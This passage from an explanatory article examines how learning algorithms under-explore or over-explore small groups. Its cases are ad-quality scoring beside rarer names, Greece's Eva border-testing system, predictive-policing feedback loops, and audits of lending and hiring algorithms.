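Although a greedy algorithm has no feelings about a group, it could neglect the group after a few early departures, just as the managers did. But it could draw on far more data. Benson and Lepage calculate that combining the first experiences of a store's four or five managers would reduce the chance of an entirely bad first impression from 20–25% to less than 1%. The managers in the study hired about 46,000 Black workers in total, enough for an algorithm to estimate the share who left early to within about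 0.4 percentage points.

With such precise estimates, the algorithm would also detect the two-point difference in early departures between Black and white hires. If it used race in its predictions, it might therefore favour white applicants slightly. This would be statistical discrimination based on a correct average, and more data would not remove it.

Combining data also spreads any remaining mistake, since a shared algorithm would repeat it in every store. The risk is greatest when a group is much smaller than this one, or when the algorithm makes separate estimates for each location or type of job.

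### Advertisements beside rarer names

Advertising systems also have to learn from their own choices, because they have no data on how many people click on a new advertisement until they show it. Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google searches for names typically given to Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements for background checks than searches for names typically given to white people. The study did not establish why.

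Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, investigated one possible reason by buying advertisements. They combined 62 first names with 14 common surnames, left out three full names that belonged to well-known people, and ran a separate Google campaign for each of the remaining 865. The campaigns ran for six weeks in 2019, and all used the same advertisement for information about federal government jobs and a maximum bid of $10 per click.

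Google gives each campaign a quality score, which depends largely on how often it expects people to click. It may stop showing an advertisement with a low score. If Google is still willing to show the advertisement, it calls the campaign "eligible".

| Result | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average searches per month for each name | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average times Google showed the advertisement | 13 | 88 |
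| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a quality score after six weeks | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

People clicked at similarly low rates in both groups, and every quality score Google gave the advertisement was low. But Google took longer to score it for the rarer names, so an unpopular advertisement was more likely to remain available beside a Black name.

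Google learned slowly about a small group but was not locked in, because it kept the advertisement available until it had enough data to reject it, and each display brought it closer to that point. After six weeks, it had rejected the advertisement more often for the common names than for the rare ones.

Lambrecht and Tucker argue that collecting the same amount of data from each group is still unequal treatment. If a system has to show an advertisement to 100 people in each group before rejecting it, and the groups have 300 and 3,000 members, then 33% of the smaller group see it but only 3% of the larger one. Members of the smaller group are therefore ten times as likely to be among those who provide the data.

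The number of searches appears to explain much of the difference. When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for it, the gap in eligibility fell from 11 percentage points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Competition from other advertisers also contributed. When they controlled for the estimated price of a place on the first page of results but not for the number of searches, the gap fell to 6.5 points.

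The table probably overstates how many people saw an unwanted advertisement for longer. Google never showed the advertisement for 108 of the Black names and 16 of the white ones, and these names account for most of the campaigns without a quality score. Excluding them, 19% of campaigns for Black names were still eligible, compared with 11% for white names. The advertisement was also harmless, so the study shows one way background-check advertisements could persist, but not that this caused Sweeney's results.

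### A second test with religious terms

Lambrecht and Tucker ran a second study with 12 campaigns for searches that combined the word "discrimination" with a religious term such as "Jewish", "Muslim" or "Protestant". The advertisement led to a government page on employment law. After one day, Google had given it a low quality score for "Jewish" and "Muslim", where it had appeared 18 and 20 times, and it was no longer eligible for either term. It remained eligible for "Christian", where it had appeared 25 times and received two clicks. For each of the other nine terms, Google had shown it no more than twice and had not yet given it a low score.

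The groups with little data in this study included large religions as well as small ones. Protestants far outnumber Muslims in the United States, but nobody saw the advertisement after searching for discrimination against Protestants.

Here the content was useful, so slow learning kept a helpful advertisement available for longer. But a system can also reject a useful advertisement too quickly. If people click on an advertisement 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 viewers will click. A system that stops showing it at that point gets no further clicks to correct the mistake, which can lead to lock-in. A group that makes many searches reaches 20 viewers sooner.

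### Border tests for little-known travellers

When Greece reopened its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic, it used a reinforcement-learning system called Eva that deliberately explored. From August to the end of October 2020, Eva selected which arriving travellers to test at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Its designers describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). In August and September, Eva processed forms from about 42,000 households a day, and Greece had enough tests for about 17% of arrivals.

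Travellers gave their country, region, age and gender at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva sorted them into types, in practice by country and sometimes region, and estimated the share of each type who were infected. It used only about the last two weeks of results because infection rates changed quickly. It also used empirical Bayes, which bases each type's initial estimate on results from the other types, then adjusts it using that type's own results. This makes estimates for rarely tested types more stable.

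Eva then gave each type a risk score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it, much like an upper confidence bound. Suppose 100 recent tests of one type found no infections, while 3,000 tests of another found six. The observed rates are 0% and 0.2%, so a greedy system would favour the second type. But based only on each type's own results, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% for the first type and only about 0.4% for the second. The first type should therefore get some tests even though its earlier tests found no infections.

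The companion paper *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* explains that without these exploratory tests, a greedy system would have no recent data on types with moderate infection rates within a few days. If infections among one of those types then rose sharply, the system would not detect it. Because Eva discarded old results, it had to keep exploring for as long as it ran.

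Test results took one to two days to arrive, so Eva could have kept testing the same little-known type of traveller in the meantime. It avoided this by accounting for the information that pending tests were likely to provide. The designers also had to explain to officials why they were using scarce tests on travellers who did not seem especially risky. They showed officials charts of the uncertainty in each estimate, and they chose a scoring method partly because it was easy to explain.

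In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, when Greece could test a larger share of arrivals, the ratio fell to 1.36. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), a press release on the *Nature* version, also gives the 1.85 figure.

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the designers estimated what random testing would have found by reweighting Eva's own results. This method is more reliable here than in lending. Eva selected people only by their type and point of entry, so tested and untested travellers of the same type should have been similar.

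Published statistics could not have replaced the border tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections in August and September as policies that tested travellers according to their country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests. When Bastani and colleagues trained models on these statistics to identify countries with high infection rates among travellers, the models did little better than guessing.

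These comparisons measure the benefit of the whole system, not of exploration alone, because none includes a greedy version of Eva that used the same forms and test results. The evidence shows that a government can run an exploring system nationally and get good results, but not how many infections Eva would have missed without exploration.

Exploration also burdened the people selected, who had to isolate for one or two days while they waited for their results. A traveller of a little-known type could be more likely to be selected than one of a well-studied type with the same estimated risk. As with the job advertisement, a person in a small group could bear more of the burden of exploration.

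### When neglect is not the problem

A predictive policing system can learn too much about one area and too little about others. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models a system that sends officers to areas in proportion to the crimes already recorded there, then adds the crimes those officers find to the record. If two areas have the same crime rate and start with one recorded crime each, the long-run share of patrols sent to either area is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the time one area ends up with at least three quarters of them. If one area has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues propose that the more often police visit an area, the less likely the system should be to count a crime they find there.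 An exploration bonus would send more patrols to the neglected area, which its residents might or might not welcome.

### Lending and hiring algorithms in use

These studies cover the retailer's human managers, Google's choice of advertisements and Greece's allocation of tests. None measures how often a live lending or hiring algorithm tries applicants from different groups. In hiring, there may be little to measure so far, because Li and colleagues found no company that screened applicants with a bandit algorithm.

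For an audit, the company would have to store each applicant's group, predicted outcome and probability of acceptance at the time of the decision. Ordinary fairness checks often leave out these records. Auditors could then distinguish applicants the system accepted because their predicted outcomes were good from those it accepted to gather data. They could also check how many new outcomes were recorded for each group, and whether the system raised its estimate for a group when those outcomes were better than predicted.

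For a small group, such records could confirm that a lender was exploring, but a handful of exploratory loans would provide little evidence of whether the lender had underrated the group.
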